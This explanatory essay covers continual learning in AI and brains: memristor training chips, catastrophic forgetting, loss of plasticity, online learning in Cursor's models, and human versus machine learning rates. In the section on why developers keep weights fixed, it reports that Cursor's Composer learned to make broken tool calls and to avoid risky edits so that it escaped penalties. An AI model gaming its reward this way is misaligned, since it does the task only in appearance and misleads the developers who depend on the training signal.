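Short pulses needed a higher voltage and more updates to reach the same point, but used the least energy overall. The energy of a pulse is current × voltage × time, and a 20-nanosecond pulse is at least 10,000 times shorter than the longest ones. A chip can therefore save energy by using less for each change, even if it has to make more changes. The estimate covers only the pulses and leaves out the extra digital circuits that add up the changes.

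When the simulated chip sent its updates straight to the devices, training failed at most pulse lengths. With 20-nanosecond pulses, the weights of the final layer gathered around 0.59 instead of zero. Garg and colleagues traced this to the symmetry point. They held one device of each pair at its symmetry point and trained only the other, so that the drift pulled the weight towards zero. This corrected most of the offset and restored most of the lost accuracy without the extra circuits. But MNIST is an easy test, and the training was simulated, not done on a physical chip.

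### One material, two kinds of memory

Another approach is to put two kinds of memory on one chip, one for training and one for use. Martemucci, Rummens and colleagues did this in *A ferroelectric–memristor memory for both training and inference* (*Nature Electronics*, 2025). Ferroelectric capacitors can be written many times using little energy, which suits training, but reading one destroys its contents. Memristors can be read repeatedly, but writing to them takes more energy and wears them out. A chip with both can collect small changes in the capacitors and occasionally transfer the result to the memristors, which do the calculations.

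Both devices in this design can be made from the same stack of materials, so a factory doesn't need two separate processes. The review *Resistive switching memristors* describes such a stack, based on hafnium oxide with some silicon. It starts as a ferroelectric capacitor and works as a memristor after "forming", an electrical treatment that creates a conducting path.

The hybrid device is flexible because it has both kinds of cell on the same chip. C2N, a nanotechnology laboratory at Paris-Saclay, describes the device as switching between the two modes, but a single cell does not appear to go back and forth. *Unified Memcapacitor-Memristor Memory for Synaptic Weights and Neuron Temporal Dynamics* (2025), which studies a similar stack, reports that forming is irreversible. Learning still involves two writes, a low-energy one that collects changes and a higher-energy one that makes them available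 for use.

### Weights that can't leave their chip

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) that chips could use much less power if engineers stopped requiring them all to behave identically. Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. An analogue chip could instead learn to work with its own irregularities. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what the chip has learned is lost when the chip fails.

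Suppose the same setting gives a weight of 0.525 on one chip and 0.475 on another. During training on the first chip, the other weights adjust to make up for the error. If we copy the settings to the second chip, those adjustments don't match its errors, and thousands of small errors can add up. The second chip would have to learn by imitating the outputs of the first, which Hinton compares to education and calls "a slow and painful process". Digital models can be copied directly, and many copies can pool what they learn. Hinton adds that backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, works much better in large networks than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware.

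Copying may still be workable. In *Hinton*, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) suggests starting with an inexact copy and training it to imitate the original until the remaining errors are corrected. The same writer thinks that most of the benefit comes from calculating inside the memory, which doesn't require each chip to be unique. Designers could, for example, train a model digitally and then write it to many memristor chips, checking each weight. Copying is hardest for chips that learn on their own and rely on quirks that nobody has measured.

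Another commenter doubts that mortal chips would be worth having unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper. A million copies of a digital model can share one training run, so a mortal chip would have to learn by imitation with about a millionth of that run's energy, or make up the difference by using less power afterwards. That seems more realistic for a small medical implant that adapts to one patient than for a large language model.

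### What the separation of memory and processor adds

A digital chip could put its arithmetic circuits right beside its memory and keep two of the digital computer's advantages, easy rewriting and exact copying. Neither depends on keeping memory and processor apart. Rewriting is easy because of DRAM and similar memories, and copying is exact because weights are stored as digits, so a cell with slightly too little charge still counts as a 1.

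Separating memory from processing adds flexibility. A processor can load any model that fits, and the same weights can run on many different processors. Engineers can also switch optimizers, such as from Adam to Muon, by changing the software, whereas learning on a chip that updates weights inside its memory depends on how its devices respond to pulses. A fairly small set of fast arithmetic circuits can also serve a much larger amount of dense memory. The separation is partly a necessity, because, as Li and colleagues point out, DRAM's tall, narrow capacitors are hard to build on the same chip as fast processors.

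In return, the computer has to move the weights every time it uses them. Memory accounts for about a third of the energy an AI processor uses, according to Legtchenko and colleagues, and Li and colleagues put DRAM at more than half the hardware cost of a server. Holding a terabyte of weights would take at least six B200s. Together they can read 48 terabytes per second, so one pass through all the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. A robot or an implant has only one stream of experience, so it can't share each pass across a batch of inputs.

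Chips that keep their weights close to the arithmetic circuits avoid some of this movement. Most of them use the same bulky memory as processor caches, so Olin-Ammentorp expects even the Cerebras CS-3, whose chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer, to need external memory for some models.

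## Why is it hard for a trained model to keep learning?

A computer can rewrite ten billion weights in a fraction of a second, yet developers normally freeze a language model's weights before anyone uses it. The main reason is that each weight helps store many things, so a change that adds one piece of knowledge can damage others. A network that trains for a very long time may also become worse at learning anything new.

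### How new learning erases old

A single artificial unit with two inputs is enough to show the problem:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally until both are 1. In task B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right answer is −1. Only w₁ affects the output, so training lowers it from 1 to −1. The unit then gets task B right, but its output on task A is −1 + 1 = 0, the same as before any training.

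This is called catastrophic forgetting. The unit could have done both tasks, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3 would give the right answer to each. But training on task B alone can't reach those values, because the error on task B doesn't depend on w₂. Alternating between the tasks solves the problem. Each round halves the remaining error on task A, so it falls from 2 to about 0.002 after ten rounds.

The amount of damage depends on how much the tasks overlap. If a₁ and a₂ are the inputs in task A, and b₁ and b₂ are the inputs in task B, one training step on task B changes the output on task A by

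learning rate × error on B × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

The sum in brackets is 1 in this example. If no input were active in both tasks, the sum would be 0 and the unit would forget nothing, but it also couldn't use anything from one task to help with the other.

Language models can also lose old knowledge when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. When training could change all the weights, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones, the score still fell by 71%.

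Ordinary training largely avoids this because each batch mixes text on many subjects, much like alternating between tasks A and B. Developers can do the same later by mixing old examples with new ones, which is called replay. Lin and colleagues consider replay effective but wasteful, because the amount of old material to repeat grows as the model keeps learning. Replay is also complicated for a language model that has gone through several kinds of training, such as learning from general text and then learning to follow instructions, because developers want to preserve the results of each.

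### A fast memory that teaches a slow one

People forget things too, but learning a new subject rarely makes them forget an old one. In the conversation between Burger and colleagues, Ahmad says a person can update one piece of knowledge without affecting everything else, and he calls this a major difference from current AI.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation called the complementary learning systems theory. According to the theory, the hippocampus records an experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other experiences. The cortex stores general knowledge in patterns that overlap much more, which helps it find what different experiences have in common but makes it vulnerable to forgetting. The hippocampus therefore replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, and each replay changes the cortex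 slightly. Because other experiences come between the replays, the cortex can fit the new knowledge in with the old.

McClelland and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then trained it on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick, but it damaged what the network had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with familiar examples, the network learned it more slowly, with little damage to the rest. The theory also fits the finding that damage to the hippocampus often removes recent memories but spares older ones. Researchers have since discovered that some hippocampal synapses can change after one event, which is a plausible mechanism for the fast store.

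Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a language model to a cortex without a hippocampus. If the comparison is right, protecting old knowledge would be a reason for a cortex to learn slowly even if its synapses were as easy to rewrite as a computer's memory. Learning slowly doesn't require storing each change slowly, since a computer protects old knowledge by making many small changes and can store each one in nanoseconds. The theory may explain why one experience changes the cortex only a little, but a new synapse takes hours to form because of the cell's machinery.

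The cortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what an animal already knows. In 2007, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues taught rats where to find six flavours of food. The rats then needed only a single trial to learn where to find two new flavours, and they still remembered after the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days later. A new fact that agrees with old ones needs smaller changes to shared connections, so learning it puts less existing knowledge at risk.

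Another way to reduce forgetting is to use partly separate groups of neurons for different tasks. Shi, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice. The mice had learned to sort striped patterns by the spacing of the stripes and then by their direction, or the other way round. Only 32 of the 100 most active neurons were the same under both rules, compared with about 61 expected by chance.

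Shi and colleagues also trained artificial networks in which few units were active at once and each unit's response depended on its recent activity. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones of the same capacity, though the ordinary networks often learned new material faster. The recordings don't show that separate groups of neurons protected the mice's memories. The mice did worse after each rule change and took several sessions to recover, so the separation didn't make switching easy.

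### Loss of plasticity

Long training can make a network worse at learning new things, even if it doesn't need its old knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds of object gave about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new images before moving on to the next pair.

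On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, it did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted inputs. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the network must have become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern with many network designs and settings.

Another experiment compared continued training with starting again. The network learned to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, and kept training on the old images as well. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it made the network less accurate than one trained from scratch. By 100 kinds, the network was 5% less accurate. A simulated robot learning to walk improved for about 3 million training steps, but after 20 million it failed every attempt, although its surroundings never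 changed.

In these networks, many units had become almost permanently inactive, others had become too similar to one another, and the weights had usually grown. Larger weights can make each training step less effective. The 2025 paper *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that keeping the effective learning rate from falling too far reduces the problem, and that raising it again can restore some of the conditions of early training.

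The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is continual backpropagation. It works like ordinary training, except that the computer occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a usefulness score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here h is the unit's output. The computer gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't initially affect the rest of the network. It then protects the unit from replacement for a set number of updates, since a new unit would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced immediately. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the computer replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

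This prevented the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. In the robot experiments, it worked well when combined with a method that pulls all weights towards zero. That method also helped by itself in many cases. The Adam optimizer tended to make the problem worse.

### Does it affect language models?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeated the test with text. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent individual tokens) on 5 billion tokens of each of eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and then discarded it.

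Training on other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese at first, but all of them eventually got worse at it. The smallest began to decline after one cycle, while a model with 83 million weights took seven. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of language blocks, T, before a model with P weights starts to decline:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with one billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of this size became harder to adapt after about 2 trillion tokens.

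Applying the formula to much larger models is risky. For the 31.6 billion weights of Soofi S, it gives about 31 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 26.7 trillion used to train the model. If we count only the 3.2 billion weights that Soofi S uses for each token, it gives less than 5 trillion. The measured decline was also so small that differences between languages sometimes hid it.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem by changing tasks too suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task gradually into the next and found much less loss of plasticity. They argue that many real changes are gradual, such as the word "sick" coming to mean "cool" while keeping its old meaning. But sudden changes can't be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in three models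 that trained on all eight languages mixed together.

Replaying earlier examples may help a model keep learning, as well as reduce forgetting. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, gave transformers a store of earlier examples, and the loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task without any change to the training method. They suspect that the transformers used the stored examples through in-context learning, which could reduce the need to change the weights.

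Loss of plasticity thus seems real but avoidable, at least in small networks. Dohare and colleagues note that it may not occur when a network learns only a few tasks. For a language model that needs to learn a few new facts, forgetting is the more immediate problem.

### What language models do instead

Language models get new information in three main ways: from the text in their input, from an external memory, and from retraining.

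In-context learning is the fastest. One processor running a model with ten billion weights could process a 10,000-token document in about half a second, based on the earlier estimate of 20 billion operations per token. The model keeps the results only in temporary memory, so it loses the information when the conversation ends or the document no longer fits in the input.

An external memory can store notes, past conversations or documents as text outside the model. Software searches this text for relevant parts and adds them to the model's input. The exact wording is preserved as long as the file exists. But the search has to find the right passage, and the model must process that passage again each time it is used. A saved note about how to do a task may also help less than practicing the task.

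Retraining puts knowledge into the weights. Dohare and colleagues explain that further training on new data alone tends to have either too much effect or too little, so developers usually discard the old network and train another on old and new data together. Each retraining of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Some updates are cheaper because they start from an existing model, but they still need new tests and a mixture of training material.

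The table compares these methods with changes in a brain. The times are approximate and leave out the work of preparing data for retraining.

| Change | Time before it can affect behaviour | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | about a second or less for a long document | while the text remains in the input |
| External memory | milliseconds to save, then time to find and read | until someone deletes it |
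| Retraining a large model | weeks to months | until developers replace the model |
| BTSP at an existing synapse | seconds to minutes | six of ten place fields in one test survived a day |
| New synapse | hours to days | days to years |

In-context learning is much faster than building a synapse, but it is less permanent, closer to keeping something in mind. An external memory lasts longer but works more like a notebook. Brains combine speed and permanence better. Olin-Ammentorp lists changes within the same person that take seconds, others that take hours and involve sleep, and improvements in skill that take days to months.

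Long inputs may still reduce the need for new weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the optimists' argument that a new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model could keep a record of those six months in its input and learn from that. Speech at 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would come to about 12 million words in 125 working days, or 24 million tokens at two tokens per word. A standard transformer uses all the earlier tokens to process each new one, so such a long record would make the model slower and more expensive to run than if the same knowledge were in its weights.

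### New ways to update the weights

Several recent methods are designed to change the weights with little forgetting. In their sparse memory method, Lin and colleagues replaced one of a model's layers with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 weights. The model uses only a small fraction of the slots for each token. But training every slot the model uses for a new fact still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general knowledge.

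The method therefore gives each slot a score:

share of the new batch's memory use × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

where n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, that used the slot. If all 1,000 used it, the logarithm is zero and the slot stays the same. If none did, the logarithm is about 6.9. For each new fact, the computer changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores, or 0.05% of the memory.

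After training on 1,000 facts, the model with memory layers scored only 11% lower on general questions, compared with 89% lower for full training and 71% lower for LoRA. It also learned at least as many of the new facts. A test with 1,824 Wikipedia passages gave a similar result. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to already trained models. It too reports little forgetting, whereas full training severely damaged the models' ability to solve school maths problems. These tests involve fairly small amounts of new knowledge, so they don't show that a model could keep learning for years.

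Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to improve the training material instead. Their system, SEAL, has a model read a passage and write notes containing statements that follow from it, then trains the model on those notes. Beforehand, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results, to teach the model to write more useful notes.

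A model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about new passages without seeing the text. Training directly on each passage raised this to only 33.5%. Training with notes the model wrote raised it to 39.7%, or to 47.0% after reinforcement learning. Making weights easy to change therefore helps little if the training material is in the wrong form.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to teach a model one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or shrink an update that would cause too much forgetting. With SEAL, training and testing the model on one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which is much faster than the hours a new synapse needs to form but much slower than reading the passage in context.

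A third approach, training at test time, avoids the problem by making the changes temporary. Zweiger and colleagues gave a model with one billion weights some visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. The model trained on altered versions of the examples before attempting each puzzle. It succeeded 72.5% of the time if it had already learned, through reinforcement learning, to choose the training settings, and 20% of the time if it had not. With in-context learning alone, it solved none. But the test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because suitable training could solve them.

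Continual learning may be easier to use in narrower jobs. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports tests on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations, in which models had to predict maintenance needs as the company introduced new products. Continual learning methods reduced measures of cost by more than 40% compared with other approaches, without keeping all the old sensor data.

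### Models that learn from their users

At least two widely used models, both from the code editor Cursor, have received frequent weight updates based on what users do. One of them, Tab, suggests what a programmer might type next and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). The model gets a reward when a user accepts a suggestion and a penalty when the user ignores it.

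In a simplified version of the system, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor trains its model to make only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of success. This training requires responses to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect more data. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of the suggestions they saw.

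Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that writes and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a cycle of about five hours in which the company collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, calculated new weights, tested the updated model and released it if it hadn't become significantly worse. In a comparison of versions, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply.

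Composer does learn from use, but not much like a person does. The feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of it, and every user gets the same new weights. Composer doesn't learn anything lasting from one conversation with one programmer. Cursor still makes larger changes through named releases, such as Composer 2.5 in May 2026, which it built on the same open model from the Chinese company Moonshot as Composer 2.

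General chatbots don't appear to update their weights even this often. Telling one that it did a good job doesn't change its weights during the chat, as Transformer points out. Developers may use such feedback later, but Jain writes that most release new models only every few months. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that deployed systems stop learning and depend on engineers to collect data and retrain them.

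### Why developers keep weights fixed

Cursor's experience shows why developers want to test a model before they release new weights. At first, the company threw out examples in which its model Composer made a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

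A similar fault in a general chatbot could be harder to find, because it does so many different things. An update that improves its answers about cooking might weaken its refusal to help with a dangerous request. Developers would have to repeat at least some safety tests after each update, because the earlier results apply to the old weights. Immediate learning would also let groups of users deliberately teach the model falsehoods, and the model might repeat one person's private information to someone else.

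Giving every user a separate model would limit some of these risks, but it would be expensive. At one byte per weight, a million copies of a model with ten billion weights would fill 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes). The service would also lose most of the savings from answering many people in one batch. A small set of extra weights for each user would take much less memory, but each set would still need protection against forgetting, and developers would have to find a way to test millions of slightly different models.

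## How fast do people and machines learn, per second and per example?

A language model gets most of its knowledge during training, when it processes text hundreds of thousands of times as fast as a person can read. But it trains on at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person takes in while growing up. A computer therefore learns much faster than a person per second, but much more slowly per example.

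### Ten bits per second

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

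2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Random characters carry more information each, but typists slow down sharply when they have to copy them.

The calculation counts only differences that matter for the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. Meister described the rate to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Ten such decisions can select one of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, possible actions.

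A typist may remember nothing of the text afterwards, so memory contests are a better guide to learning. In one event, contestants study random ones and zeros for five minutes and then write down what they remember. The record holder got 1,467 digits right, or 4.9 bits per second of study. In another, contestants memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards and start recalling it five minutes after they first see it. A pack can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorising one takes in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, which gives 18 bits per second.

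Zheng and Meister list higher rates for some activities: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects over half a second. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. Their own estimate for listening to English is 13 bits per second, at 1 bit per character. The speech figure is based on the information in each syllable, which accounts less for how predictable longer stretches of speech are. "About 10" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

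### Objections to the figure

Stories of photographic memory provide little evidence of a much higher rate. Zheng and Meister discuss one reported case, a person who could combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days. That would require learning roughly 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported the report. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned only about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or 4 bits per second.

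People might also learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised itself. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, a difference of log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that one simple statistic contains little information, but it doesn't measure what a child learns from years of seeing faces, rooms and moving objects, so the objection still has some force.

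Leaving out movement is a more serious gap. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would make the rate far higher, but he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories. The low figure is therefore reasonable for comparisons with a language model, though perhaps not with a robot that learns to walk.

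### Training in tokens per second

The training run for Soofi S processed 26.68 trillion tokens in 50 days, an average of 6.2 million tokens per second. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). At two tokens per word, the average that Olin-Ammentorp uses, this is about 8 tokens per second. The training run was roughly 780,000 times as fast, and a person would need 107,000 years to read the same text without stopping. Much of the difference comes from the number of processors, but even a single GPU processed about 29,000 tokens per second, or 3,700 times human reading speed.

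If each word carries 5 bits, as in the typing example, Soofi S processed about 15 million bits per second of training. By the earlier estimate, it can hold 63 to 114 billion bits in total, which is 15,000 to 26,000 bits per second of training. Its weights therefore have room for only 0.1 to 0.2% of the information in the text.

A person's lasting memory grows much more slowly. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, spread over 25 years of 16-hour days, comes to about 2 bits per second. The figures in the table describe different things, and only those from the memory contests measure learning directly.

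| What the figure describes | Bits per second | How we know it |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the human senses | about 1 billion | Estimated capacity |
| Typing | 10 | Measured behaviour, with no need to remember the text |
| Memorising digits or cards | 5 to 18 | Measured learning, tested within minutes |
| An adult's lasting memory | about 2 | Estimate based partly on memory experiments |
| Text passing through Soofi S | about 15 million | Measured token rate, with 5 bits per word assumed |
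| What Soofi S could retain | 15,000 to 26,000 | Capacity, based on experiments with other models |

Zheng and Meister also calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would collect about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this rate as the pace of a card-memory champion, but 18 bits per second would give about 7 gigabytes. Soofi S can hold an estimated 8 to 14 gigabytes, so 50 days of training could in principle store more than a person could learn in a century of study.

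Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's storage capacity at 50 terabytes. That figure is fairly low, but it is still about 10,000 times their estimate of what a person ever needs to store. If these estimates are right, a lack of storage space doesn't explain why people learn slowly.

### How many words does a learner need?

By age 20, a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar. The training text for Soofi S contains about 13 trillion words, which is 33,000 to 440,000 times as many.

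This overstates the difference in learning ability, because the two learners don't end up with the same knowledge. A model trained on a large share of the web learns facts about medicine, law and programming, a combination few people know. A fairer test is to train a model on as much language as a child encounters and check what it learns.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits how much text language models can train on. Its main tracks allow either 10 million words or 100 million, which is about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. In the first year, the winning design scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Given pairs of similar sentences, it picked the grammatical one about 86% of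 the time after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT did much worse on a test of basic knowledge about the world, scoring about 58% where guessing would again give 50%. A child's amount of text seems to be enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not what a child knows about objects, places and other people.

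The 2024 organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score better. Teams could go over the same small body of text many times, which a child can't do with speech. For the 2025 contest, the organisers limited entries to ten passes through the text and used GPT-BERT as one of the baselines.

### What children see as well as hear

Children also learn from sight, touch and other senses, so a word count leaves out most of their experience. Xie and Alanwar report a calculation by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks text alone is not enough for human-level intelligence. By his calculation, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes (1,000 terabytes) through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets.

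The gap shrinks with newer models and a lower estimate for the eye. At six bytes per word, counting the space, the training text for Soofi S is about 80 terabytes, so LeCun's figure is only 12 times as large. Xie and Alanwar also cite an estimate, based on recordings from guinea pig cells, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. At that rate, two eyes would send 144 terabytes over four years with 11 waking hours a day, less than twice the text for Soofi S.

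The amount of raw data is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by Gwern, makes this objection and points out that AI systems can represent an image with a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If a child saw a completely new image every second, each worth 1,000 tokens, the total by age four would be 58 billion tokens, about 1/460 of the amount used to train Soofi S.

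Evidence from people who lack a sense also suggests that the amount of sensory data matters less than it might seem. Gwern notes that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People born blind learn about appearance from language. In the research that Xie and Alanwar review, blind people's judgments of the shape, texture and size of animals largely agreed with those of sighted people, but less so on colour.

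But blind children still touch objects, move around and find out what their actions do, so these findings don't show that text can replace all direct experience. Choosing what to explore could also help, since in theory a learner who picks informative examples needs far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains the gap, because children often choose badly and will watch the same video hundreds of times. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it leaves open how much a child gains from asking a question at the right moment.

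### What evolution supplies

Evolution gives a baby's brain a head start that a model with random weights lacks, so the model may need more data.

Zheng and Meister use the genome to limit how much information this head start can contain. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, and each holds 2 bits because it can be one of four kinds. Even if every base helped to build the brain, the total would be 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is one bit for every 17,000. This is too little to list the connections individually, so the genome has to encode general rules instead.

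Such rules can still be powerful. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and neurons of one type connect in similar ways across the whole field of view. One gene can therefore change the wiring in thousands of places. Engineers use the same idea in convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights to every part of an image. The rule is short, but because of it the network doesn't have to learn the same feature separately for each position.

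The limit of 0.8 gigabytes is therefore a poor measure of how useful the head start is. It also doesn't include the experience that evolution used to find good rules. But evolution can't have prepared the brain for every skill. Writing is too recent to have shaped the genome, as Xie and Alanwar point out, yet people can learn to read.

The evidence from direct comparisons is mixed. Gwern mentions experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and trained transformers on simulations of what the chicks saw. Like the chicks, the transformers could learn to recognise an object from new angles, so for this narrow task they needed no more visual experience than a newborn animal.

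In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people depend on what they already know. They altered a simple video game so that its objects and surfaces no longer looked or behaved in familiar ways. Players normally finished the game in about two minutes, but with some changes they took more than 20. People's quick learning in that game came largely from earlier knowledge, though the experiment couldn't separate inherited knowledge from knowledge learned since birth.

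### Using more computing instead of more text

A developer with little text can train a model on it several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were almost as useful as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass helped less. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise the exact wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. This is called overfitting.

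Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied a more extreme case in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They limited the text to 200 million tokens and looked for the best result that any amount of computation could achieve. Their method had four parts:

1. They trained on the text many times.
2. To limit overfitting, they used much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The best setting was 30 times as strong as usual.
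3. They made the models larger, which kept helping once the weight decay was right.
4. They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model makes some mistakes that the others don't, so part of the error cancels out.

They extended the trend to very large models and groups of models, and estimated that the full method needed 5.17 times less text than their baseline. Instead of running the whole group, a user could run a single smaller model trained to imitate it. One that was eight times smaller kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

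The company Q Labs reported a larger gain in March 2026. Its group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. This is the company's own result. Both projects measured how well the models predicted text, not how much they understood.

Training five models of the same size for ten passes each takes 50 times as much computation as training one for a single pass, and larger models take even more. Even if Soofi S could also learn from a tenth as much text, it would still need at least 3,300 times as many words as a person. The experiments used far less text than that, so nobody knows whether the reduction would be as large.

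A learner can also use computation to think about each new piece of information before it asks for more. For instance, a model may compare several explanations of what it has seen and choose an action that would rule some out. Games with unknown rules are a good way to test this.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo an action or select a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words or numbers, and avoid cultural symbols such as green for "go".

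Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Most games take a person a few minutes. The designers had a program play up to a million random moves to check that it couldn't get past the later levels by luck.

The benchmark measures how many actions a player needs. Thinking doesn't count as an action, whether it takes place in a person's head or in a long calculation by a model. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the player takes a larger number, a, the score for that level is

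(h / a)²

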